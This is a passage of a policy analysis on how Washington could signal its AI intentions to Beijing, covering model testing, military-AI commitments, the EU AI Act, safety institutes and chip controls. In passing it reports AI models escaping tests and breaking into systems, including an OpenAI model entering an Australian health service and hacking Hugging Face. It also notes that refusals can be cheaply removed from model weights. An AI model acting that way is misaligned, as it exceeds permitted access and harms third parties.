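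The scores themselves are much less sensitive. CAISI has already published several scores for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic would not release to the public, including 57.2 per cent on the exploit test. Beijing therefore knows roughly how well the model can hack, at least on that test. Beijing would learn more from seeing which flaws the model exploited and how.

The political damage could be harder to limit. In a report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models and called for penalties. In the foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that Congress later had to pay to remove from American networks. A president who let Chinese experts test Claude a few weeks after that report would struggle to explain that the experts would see only scores.

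One of the better arguments for an exchange comes from the same report, which warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect, a problem that downloading the weights does not solve. American testers would be more likely to find such behaviour if they could read a Chinese developer's internal records, but no Chinese company is likely to open its records unless an American company does too.

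### What access would show about American intentions

Chinese testers could use an exchange to check whether American warnings about AI are true. The specialists who suspect Anthropic of exaggerating the danger would have to drop part of that suspicion if they watched Mythos break into a network they had built themselves.

Chinese officials would not learn from testing an American model what Washington meant to do with it. Governments can display powerful weapons to frighten rivals, as they do in military parades. Officials who had just seen an American model take over a copy of a Chinese network might well decide to build China's own models faster.

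Letting China freely use a model like Mythos would be a large concession, but Beijing would learn little from it about whether the aim is containment. A government pursuing containment would refuse because it wants to keep its lead, and one worried only about AI risk would refuse because it does not want more people to have a dangerous hacking tool. Beijing therefore cannot infer much from the refusal of the Mythos request either.

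Publishing the faults of American models alongside those of Chinese ones better distinguishes a government that fears AI from one that uses safety tests to persuade other countries to buy American. A government that fears AI wants people to find the faults, while the other would lose a selling point, but only if the American models did badly. They would probably do well on jailbreaks, as they did in the first CAISI test, and Lutnick would have been happy to publish that result jointly with Beijing.

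The subject would therefore have to be one that might embarrass Americans, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal models. Washington could arrange for a few Chinese scientists to read the records of what those models did and question the engineers, after the companies had removed anything that would help someone train or attack a model. A government pursuing containment would hate to give a rival detailed evidence of American failures, while one concerned mainly with AI risk would want Chinese developers to learn from them before their own models failed in the same way.

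The companies would bear much of the embarrassment, so Beijing would learn little about the White House's intentions unless the administration proposed the visit publicly and defended it in Congress. The administration could cancel the next visit at any time, though it could not take back what the scientists had already read. Even then, a patient government bent on containment might accept some embarrassment in return for Chinese trust, because the visit would barely reduce the American lead.

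## Promises about military use, emergencies and superior AI

Washington could also promise not to abuse superior AI, and limit what it could do to other countries with it. American companies would still build models as fast as before, and Chinese companies would still lack the best chips. Americans would give up neither growth nor their lead, so a government determined to stay ahead could agree to this more easily than to any limit on developers.

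### Fear of the winner

A country that falls behind in AI loses some growth and some export markets. It may also face a rival that can shut down its power grid or disable its weapons, and can get what it wants just by threatening to do so. Patell and Guest write that very powerful AI might give the United States capabilities such as new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and expertly designed influence operations.

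American officials have the same fear about China. Bessent said in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI (Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Some people in Beijing have probably drawn the same conclusion about an American victory.

Suppose falling behind in AI would do China 5 units of harm through lost growth and bring a one-in-five chance of American coercion, which would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm from coercion is 20 units, four times the harm from lost growth. A believable promise that halved the chance of coercion would be worth 10 units to Beijing, even if China got no extra chips.

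Some Americans would object to conceding anything to a rival. Patell and Guest reply that concessions would protect the United States, because a frightened rival might start a war before the Americans got too far ahead. They note that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

### What the two governments have agreed

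Biden gave up nothing when he and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, because his administration had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human in the loop. Few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine. The most likely exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system to retaliate in that case, and China might be tempted to do the same if American AI became good enough to find its missiles.

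The channel for AI incidents is newer and vaguer. In September 2026 the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese State Council's version used "AI" instead, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent has said that each side should quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what to do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

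OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. It found no evidence that the model had opened patients' records. With no threshold for warnings, it is unclear whether an accident like this in a third country would require telling Beijing. Christopher LaRoche, a writer cited by EconoTimes, worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

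The main public evidence for the November 2026 understanding is a television interview that Bessent gave after the Shenzhen summit. According to AsiaOne, he described the understanding broadly as humans taking part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and more narrowly as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose its own target would break the broader promise but probably not the narrower one. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires only "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force, so it does not rule out such drones.

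Xinhua reported that Xi spoke more generally at the same meeting, saying that the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had told American visitors much the same in October, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), so Xi may have been repeating an existing position rather than making a new promise.

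| Commitment | What is written down | What Beijing could check | What a breach would cost Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (2024) | One sentence in official accounts of the meeting | Almost nothing, because nuclear command systems are secret | Some reputation, if anyone found out |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | One sentence in each government's summary, with no procedure | Whether a warning came, once an incident becomes public | Embarrassment, and fewer Chinese warnings in return |
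| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Apparently no joint text | Very little, unless China captured a weapon and took it apart | Some reputation, and a reason for China to automate too |

The channel could produce evidence more easily than the other two. AI accidents often become public, as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did, and Beijing can then check whether Washington warned it. An early warning about an embarrassing American accident would be stronger evidence than any further statement about the channel.

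Human involvement may prevent fewer disasters than it seems to. An AI error nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in the spring of 2026, according to military sources cited by CNN and reported in TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* (2026). Officers would presumably have had to approve the operation, so they could have acted on the false information without breaking the rule Bessent described. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI can speed up a nuclear crisis, flood leaders with information and reinforce their blind spots even while a human makes every decision. In such cases a working telephone line would help more than human approval, and CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military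 crisis communications.

### Rules for American AI and the people who use it

None of these agreements covers what the United States would do with a large lead in AI. Patell and Guest propose several measures that would cover this, and most of them need no new technology.

Developers train their models to follow documents, often called model specifications, that set out how a model should behave. One option is for American developers to add a rule against helping to violate another country's sovereignty, which the United States has already pledged to respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 statement with China. If an official asked the model to plan the sabotage of a foreign power grid, it should refuse.

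But training does not reliably produce the behaviour a developer wants, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its refusals. Beijing could read the new rule, but it would also have to believe that every American model it knew about followed the rule and that there were no secret models that didn't. To rule out secret models, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States.

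The word "sovereignty" would also be a problem. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, and in Shenzhen Xi warned Trump about the island. Beijing would interpret the rule as forbidding models from helping to defend Taiwan. No American government is likely to accept a rule that forbids such help.

Limits built into chips would be harder to remove than limits written in a document. Researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which could keep the models running on a chip from having certain abilities. The technology may take several more years to develop. Even then, a model that could not design weapons might still do general research that someone else turned into a weapon. Chinese inspectors would also want to examine the chips for hidden ways around the limits, and American companies would be reluctant to let them.

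The government could also restrict how its own staff use AI. It could let very few people use a model without the sovereignty rule, audit what they did with it, and change the rule only through a public process. Patell and Guest think such procedures would be minor but real obstacles to misuse. A president who had decided to coerce China could probably override them.

New weapons are a harder problem because the Pentagon hides its most sensitive ones in special access programmes. For some of these, it can brief only a few senior members and staff of Congress's defence and intelligence committees. The Pentagon could give up that exemption for weapons developed with AI, and declare that it would use them only in response to aggression. But announcing this would suggest that such weapons were coming, which could frighten Beijing more than the new rules reassured it.

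Washington could appoint people with long records of restraint to run these programmes. But Chinese officials may not be able to see those records from abroad, and the appointees could change their minds or leave office.

Congress could take a more durable step by tightening its control over the use of force. Under current law, a president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. But the Obama administration argued that the bombing of Libya in 2011 did not count as hostilities, and other presidents have found similar ways around the law. Covert action leaves a larger gap, because a president can sometimes inform only eight congressional leaders, or tell Congress afterwards.

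A new law would have to account for AI. Patell and Guest cite a 2014 bill that defined significant armed conflict as combat involving "members of the armed forces lasting more than a week". An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Beijing could read a law that covered such attacks, and a later president could not repeal it alone. But Congress has not passed any of the recent bills that Patell and Guest list, and a president can threaten a rival without using force.

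### Deposits, locks and closed options

Patell and Guest also describe more speculative measures that would physically or financially bind the United States. They think the US government is very unlikely to accept these measures today, and they are far from sure that it should.

With an escrow, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If it could get the assets back on a fixed date, an aggressive government would wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest AI chips, because the United States could keep many of them in another country indefinitely and still use them over the internet. The host country would seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival.

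The deposit would have to be enormous. In the earlier example, exploiting a decisive advantage was worth 20 to an aggressive government, so the government would have to lose at least 20 by doing so. But with very powerful AI, it might be able to take the chips back by force. If the host had only an even chance of destroying them first, the deposit would have to be worth at least 40. Chips also lose value as newer ones appear, so Washington would have to keep replacing those in the deposit. Beijing could easily count the chips, but it would need a host that would dare to punish the United States, and American companies would need one that would not steal their models.

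Another idea is to build "active shields", weapons that fire only after detecting an enemy attack and so cannot be used to start a war. But the owner might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and the enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A missile that disables itself on entering a particular country's airspace is simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. But an American missile that disabled itself in Chinese airspace would not deter China. Washington could therefore accept the lock on only part of its arsenal, and Beijing would not be reassured unless the lock covered most of it.

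A penalty could also be automatic. For example, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. When European governments used that clause in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so the supposedly automatic penalty still depended on other governments to enforce it. A power switch would avoid that problem, but an enemy might set it off by deception and shut down American defences.

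The strongest promise would remove the option of coercion. American AI would either lack the abilities needed to overpower another country or refuse to use them, no matter who asked. If Beijing could be sure of this, it would no longer have to guess at American intentions. But dangerous abilities may emerge as models become more generally capable, so developers would have to find and suppress them, and make sure that each model passed the restriction on to the models it helped to build.

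That would mean making part of a model's behaviour impossible to change later. The ability to correct a model's goals is widely considered one of the main protections against losing control of it. A measure meant to win trust for American AI safety proposals could therefore make American AI more dangerous.

### Whether weak promises can add up

Critics can say that promises about use are so easy to make that they aren't credible. This is mostly true of the three existing agreements. An American government that planned to coerce China later could have accepted all of them, because they leave it everything it would need to do so. The AI dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation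 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

A promise that is easy to make can still help prevent accidents, which neither government wants. The criticism is harder to answer when the fear is coercion. Washington is least likely to accept the deposits and locks that could restrain an aggressive government, and most of the measures it might accept would restrain such a government only slightly.

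Patell and Guest reply that several weak measures together may be enough for a rival that is merely uncertain. When Beijing put each of its three doubts at 50 per cent, one half-convincing signal brought the danger below the 10 per cent it would tolerate. Suppose Beijing instead thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Washington would abuse a decisive advantage. With its other estimates unchanged, the danger starts at 20 per cent. The table shows how the danger changes if Washington adopts several measures, each of which all restrained governments but only half of aggressive ones would accept.

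| Measures adopted | Danger if each measure puts off a different half of aggressive governments at random | Danger if the same half accepts every measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 16.7% |

Three weak measures are enough in the middle column, but in the last column the second and third add nothing. Layering therefore works only if aggressive governments would dislike the measures for different reasons. The same patient president could easily accept a presidential declaration, a cautious appointment and a new line in a model specification. A war-powers law, an end to the Pentagon's secrecy exemption and a large deposit of chips abroad would make a better combination. The first would limit the president's freedom of action, the second would reduce the armed forces' secrecy, and the third would cost the government or companies a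 lot of money.

A package could also backfire by convincing Beijing that Washington expects to win. If the three measures in the middle column also led Beijing to put the chance that the United States was on course for a decisive advantage at 75 per cent instead of 50, the danger would rise from 8.3 per cent back to 12.5 per cent. Washington would do better to adopt such measures early, as general rules on the use of force, than to announce them just after a breakthrough.

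Even if Beijing fully believed these promises, they would not disprove containment. A government can want to keep China's AI industry behind without meaning to threaten China with its own AI, so chip controls would look the same to Beijing as before. But China would have less to fear from falling behind, and so less reason to treat every proposal to slow AI development as a threat to its survival.

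## What European and other allied governments could offer

US allies have few frontier AI developers. But American and Chinese companies both want European customers, and Chinese chip factories rely on Dutch and Japanese machines. Allied governments also help decide who belongs to the bodies that study AI risk. They could use these powers to show the Chinese government that a Western safety rule need not be aimed at China.

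### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers any company whose models reach users in the EU, wherever it is based. Every provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks and biological incidents among these risks.

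The EU has postponed other parts of the law. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that in June 2026 the Council approved later dates for the rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
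| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into other products |

The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test a model, order the provider to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November it had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It had apparently not fined any model provider by early December.

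An American ally is therefore questioning the kind of company that CCTV wanted Washington to investigate, with the power to punish a bad answer.

Enforcement is still limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pour Demain, a think tank, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the AI Office could act when OpenAI's models escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

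American pressure began well before the EU started enforcing the AI Act. In August 2025 the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign its voluntary code of practice, a set of steps for complying with the Act (Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). In July 2026 Trump announced a trade investigation over European fines on American technology companies and said the EU was "robbing" them (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). None of those fines were imposed under the AI Act, but a fine on OpenAI would presumably get the same response. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, adds that the Act could make it harder for the United States to stay ahead of China in technology.

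That complaint is useful evidence for Beijing, because a European government that mainly wanted to help Washington stay ahead would be unlikely to risk American tariffs to enforce a law that burdens American companies most. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took less than half of that. Such a threshold applies first to the developers of the largest models, unlike chip controls, which restrict developers who are trying to catch up.

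The EU has other reasons to regulate American companies, such as making room for European ones, and it has no lead in AI to give up. Chinese officials can learn from the EU's AI Act that Europeans regulate AI for their own purposes, but very little about the US government, which opposes the Act.

Chinese business writers have so far treated the Act as a compliance problem. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) explained the new powers without suggesting that they were aimed at China. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) noted that Chinese model developers had not signed a second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. It described them as caught from both sides, because signing would ease their way into Europe but might lead Beijing to restrict the export of their most advanced models. Two articles are weak evidence of what officials think, but their tone is very different from that of the replies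 to Amodei.

The office's tone could change once it deals with a Chinese company. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral among the signatories, but no major Chinese developer. MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* cites an internal document showing that the office was watching DeepSeek over state surveillance, military uses and misuse. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether, for the same reasons, it also watches American developers that work for the Pentagon. An order to withdraw a Chinese open-weight model would also not affect copies that Europeans had already downloaded.

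Beijing can therefore learn more from how the office applies the Act than from its text. The office could ask Chinese and American developers the same questions and publish the answers in the same form. If it then fined an American company for a failure it had also punished in a Chinese one, while Trump was threatening tariffs, Beijing would have good evidence that Europeans care more about the failure than about the company's nationality.

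### Who belongs to the safety institutions

Britain took a political risk when it invited China to the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Liz Truss, a former prime minister from the governing party, publicly asked Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation. He replied that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. China sent a vice-minister and signed the summit's declaration. The next day, governments and companies reached a narrower agreement on testing new models, but China was not part of it.

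The signatories of the declaration promised to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* traces what followed. Chinese representatives attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and Zhipu, the Chinese company now known as Z.ai, signed its voluntary safety commitments. But China was not among the governments that agreed there to build a network of safety institutes. When the network first met in San Francisco that November, it had ten members:

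- Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea
- Britain, France, the European Union and the United States

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, saying that it had helped to modernise China's armed forces. The department may have been right, but other Chinese developers will have noticed that Zhipu was sanctioned eight months after joining a Western safety effort.

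The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it (CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*). China has apparently still not joined, though it could be represented by the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links several existing institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the association's main function was to speak for China abroad, and that it did not seem set up to test frontier models itself.

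Giving China full membership in the network would expose some sensitive test methods, and the United States might leave in protest. Britain has particular reason to fear an American reaction, because its testers depend on American companies for early access to models. Including China only in the network's work on measurement would be less risky. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used Britain's public testing software to assess Chinese and foreign models, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The two sides could compare how they score the same public test without revealing anything new.

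The offer would be a modest signal. A government bent on containment would dislike giving China the status of a fellow regulator, but it would give up no technology, and the members could stop inviting China at any time.

Allies could instead join a body that China leads. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia among them and says the organisation is outside the United Nations. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its declared aim as AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". At the launch, Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental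 AI cooperation organization* (2026)) and promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years.

No major Western democracy has joined. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many members probably see American chip controls that way. A European government that joined would be going against Washington's wishes and lending prestige to a forum where it would sit alongside Russia and could expect to hear this complaint often.

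One precedent is Britain's application in March 2015 to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China had founded. An unnamed American official accused Britain of "constant accommodation" of Beijing. Germany, France and Italy followed Britain within days. The Europeans gained some influence over the bank's rules, and the bank survived the later quarrels. But five years after applying, Britain barred Huawei from its 5G networks, partly because of American sanctions on the company. Beijing could have inferred little from Britain's membership about how it would treat Chinese technology once Washington objected.

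A new organisation might suit both sides better. According to Uuk, Finland and Norway are leading a proposal, backed by 20 other countries and the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety. If they asked China to help write the founding agreement, it would not have to join a Western body late, on terms it had no part in setting, and the Europeans would not have to endorse WAICO. The United States would probably stay out at first, since Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Without US participation, the monitors would have no assured access to most of the models that matter.

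### Dutch and Japanese machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019 by withholding an export licence. When the United States restricted exports of its own chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it wanted the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their controls too. The Dutch trade minister said in November that her country would not copy the American rules one for one, but the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to new limits early the next year. Japan restricted 23 kinds of equipment from July 2023, and the Netherlands restricted some of ASML's older machines from September, then more of them in 2024.

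Both governments said they were protecting security and had no particular country in mind. Beijing, with reason, mostly blamed Washington for pressing them.

The Dutch and Japanese governments could separate these limits from American policy without dropping them. They could publish their own military reasons for each restriction, base licensing decisions on their own intelligence, and refuse to add a machine to the list merely because Washington asked. They might then allow more sales to factories that make simple chips for cars and appliances, while still withholding the most advanced machines.

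The main risk to the Netherlands and Japan would be American retaliation. In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to many foreign-made chipmaking machines that contain American technology, but it exempted machines from the Netherlands and Japan because both countries had their own rules. It could end that exemption, which would leave ASML badly exposed because it makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego. Both countries also rely on American forces for their defence, and Japan has more to fear than the Netherlands from better Chinese weapons.

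On the other hand, the companies would earn money. China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so a Dutch government that cared only about exports would also want to relax the limits. As with the H200, a profitable sale is weak evidence of goodwill. Beijing could still learn that the Dutch would defy Washington and accept the consequences.

A government worried about AI itself might also hesitate to allow more sales of ASML's older machines. Chinese factories have used them to make fairly advanced chips for Huawei, so more sales could add to the computing power available for frontier training. It would be safer to start with repairs and spare parts for machines that already make ordinary chips, though inspectors would have to check what the factories produced.

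### Whether allies can hold Washington to a promise

A sceptic in Beijing would say that none of this matters much, because Americans own the leading models and can usually bring their allies into line. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. The government said it was acting for its own reasons, but court papers showed that American officials had told it months earlier that the company would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape American restrictions. When Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, Europeans lost access along with other foreign users.

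This is a strong objection to treating allied gestures as evidence of American intentions. France could join WAICO without changing anyone's estimate of what Washington wants. Allies can do more by giving Washington more to lose if it breaks its word.

Suppose an American president promises not to tighten limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. A later government that wanted containment might gain, say, 8 units by breaking the promise and lose 2 in embarrassment, so it would break the promise. But if the Netherlands and Japan had passed laws keeping their own limits where they are, China could go on buying from them, and the American gain would fall to 3. If the EU would also respond to a broken promise by withdrawing a trade concession worth 2, the total loss would rise to 4, and even a government that wanted containment would do better to keep the promise.

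European law can support an American limit in a similar way. If Congress required developers to manage the risk of losing control of their models and later repealed the requirement, the AI Act would still impose a comparable duty on the developer of every advanced model sold in Europe. The AI Office could also report publicly if an American company stopped complying, and the Chinese government would be more likely to believe it than an American regulator. However, a company could keep a model off the European market, and the office has little power over models that a company uses only internally.

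The weak point is that the allies might not carry out their part. They would have to put up with American anger to keep a promise to China, and in 2022 the Dutch held out against American pressure for only a few months. If Beijing encouraged the allies to hold out longer, Washington would suspect it of trying to split the alliance, as Scowcroft suspected Gorbachev in 1989, and might tighten its own controls.

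An American president who wanted Beijing's trust could avoid much of this by asking the allies for such laws. The request would be a better signal than anything the allies could do alone, because a government that planned to break its promise would not want them to increase the consequences of breaking it.

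## Contradictory messages and changes of government

A president's well-chosen signal could still fail. Other American officials may contradict it the next day, a later government may withdraw it, or Beijing may find it useful to look unconvinced. Two episodes from the autumn of 2026 show how this can happen, although neither began with a signal that required Washington to give up much.

### A channel and a speech, September 2026

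On 8 September Bessent said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Twelve days later he met He Lifeng in New York and proposed the channel for AI incidents. "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats," he told reporters (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). He left chip controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

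The next day, *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026) cited sources who said Trump had not yet decided whether to approve the channel. On 22 September he rejected global AI rules at the United Nations and said of AI, "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in". On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. A few hours later Xi, standing next to him, said that AI should stay "always under human control", as Roytburg reported.

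These statements conflict less than they seem to. Trump rejected global rules, but a warning line between two governments is not a global rule and does not slow anyone down. Bessent later said that Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) reports a May interview in which Bessent said that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all.

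But in September, officials in Beijing heard Treasury Secretary Bessent propose an emergency AI notification channel that the president had apparently not approved, and then heard the president mock the worries behind it. The Chinese commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI, but China was noncommittal about the channel, according to a Wired report cited by Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*. On 3 October, almost two weeks after Bessent proposed the channel, the headline of Brown (2026) still described it as a future proposal: *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*.

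Outside analysts mostly saw confusion or indifference. Dylan Welch wrote in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* that Trump had sent mixed messages by playing down the dangers while his administration reviewed new models before release. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wrote in *Triumph or Procrastination?*, a collection of comments (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), that neither government wanted to slow down and that China suspected American safety rhetoric was a way to "lock it in second place".

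### A chip rule and a summit, November 2026

Bessent also said in his "de-risk" speech, at a dinner in New York on 10 November, that Trump and Xi's relationship now defined relations between their countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said at the same dinner that cooperation might not solve every problem but none could be solved without it. Six days later the Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule. Trump landed in Shenzhen on 18 November, and the rule took effect on the day he met Xi, as AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) pointed out.

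On 17 November the Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry objected that the rule departed from the consensus of the two heads of state. The ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The next day Xi met Trump at the airport. Ng reported that Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. China's account of their meeting then omitted chip controls.

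Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that officials in Beijing blamed the rule partly on divisions inside the administration, and so had a reason to protect their relationship with the president. The commerce ministry's complaint fits her explanation, because the ministry accused Washington of departing from something Trump had agreed to.

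The officials she described were only partly right. Rhodium Group also describes a struggle inside the administration, in which the Treasury and the National Security Council took over chip policy from a hesitant Commerce Department. But that means the Treasury Secretary, who ran the AI talks and sat beside Trump in Shenzhen, was also behind the toughest chip rule of Trump's second term, so Beijing could not simply side with officials who wanted to talk against those who wanted to restrict chips.

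Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, was calmer, telling AsiaOne that Beijing regarded "these noises" as a natural part of the relationship. But he added that the Chinese had learned to keep their side of an agreement "step by step". By November, China was on schedule with its promised soybean purchases but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. A government that treated AI promises the same way would adopt an agreed limit slowly and hold something back in case Washington changed course.

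### Many senders

Beijing hears from the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department, Congress and the heads of AI companies, and each can undermine the others' signals, whereas signalling models usually treat a government as one sender. In October 2026, a month after the first AI dialogue, Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's commerce ministry objected (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). In the week of the Shenzhen summit, a House committee called for limits on investment in China's aerospace sector, and a senator proposed revoking China's normal trade status.

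Restraint is fragile in such a system because any one sender can break it. Suppose each of the five senders has a 90 per cent chance of going a year without a new measure against China, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is 59 per cent. If the president made the White House, Treasury and Commerce act as a single sender, the chance would rise to 73 per cent. He could not raise it much further without Congress and the companies.

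The heads of American AI companies sometimes look like officials, which many Chinese observers assume they are. On 23 September Amodei and Altman spoke to the UN Security Council about rules for AI. Altman and Musk were due at Trump's state dinner for Xi the next day. Rhodium describes Musk, who owns an AI company, as one of the president's technology advisers. It also cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation into a suspected supplier of restricted chips after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department.

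The heads of AI and chip companies disagree with one another and with the president. Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Musk favoured. If Beijing takes Amodei's wish for a wider lead as government policy, it will be too suspicious of Trump, who does not share his plan. The November rule would have come as a shock to Beijing if it had taken Huang's enthusiasm for selling chips as policy.

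It is also hard to tell whether contradictory messages are deliberate. A government that wanted to contain China could have its Treasury Secretary offer talks while another department tightened export controls, but the same thing could also happen under a divided government with no plan.

### Promises that may not outlast a government

In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and each of the last three presidential elections changed the party in the White House. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. Officials can also change their minds while still in office, which is the type-shift problem.

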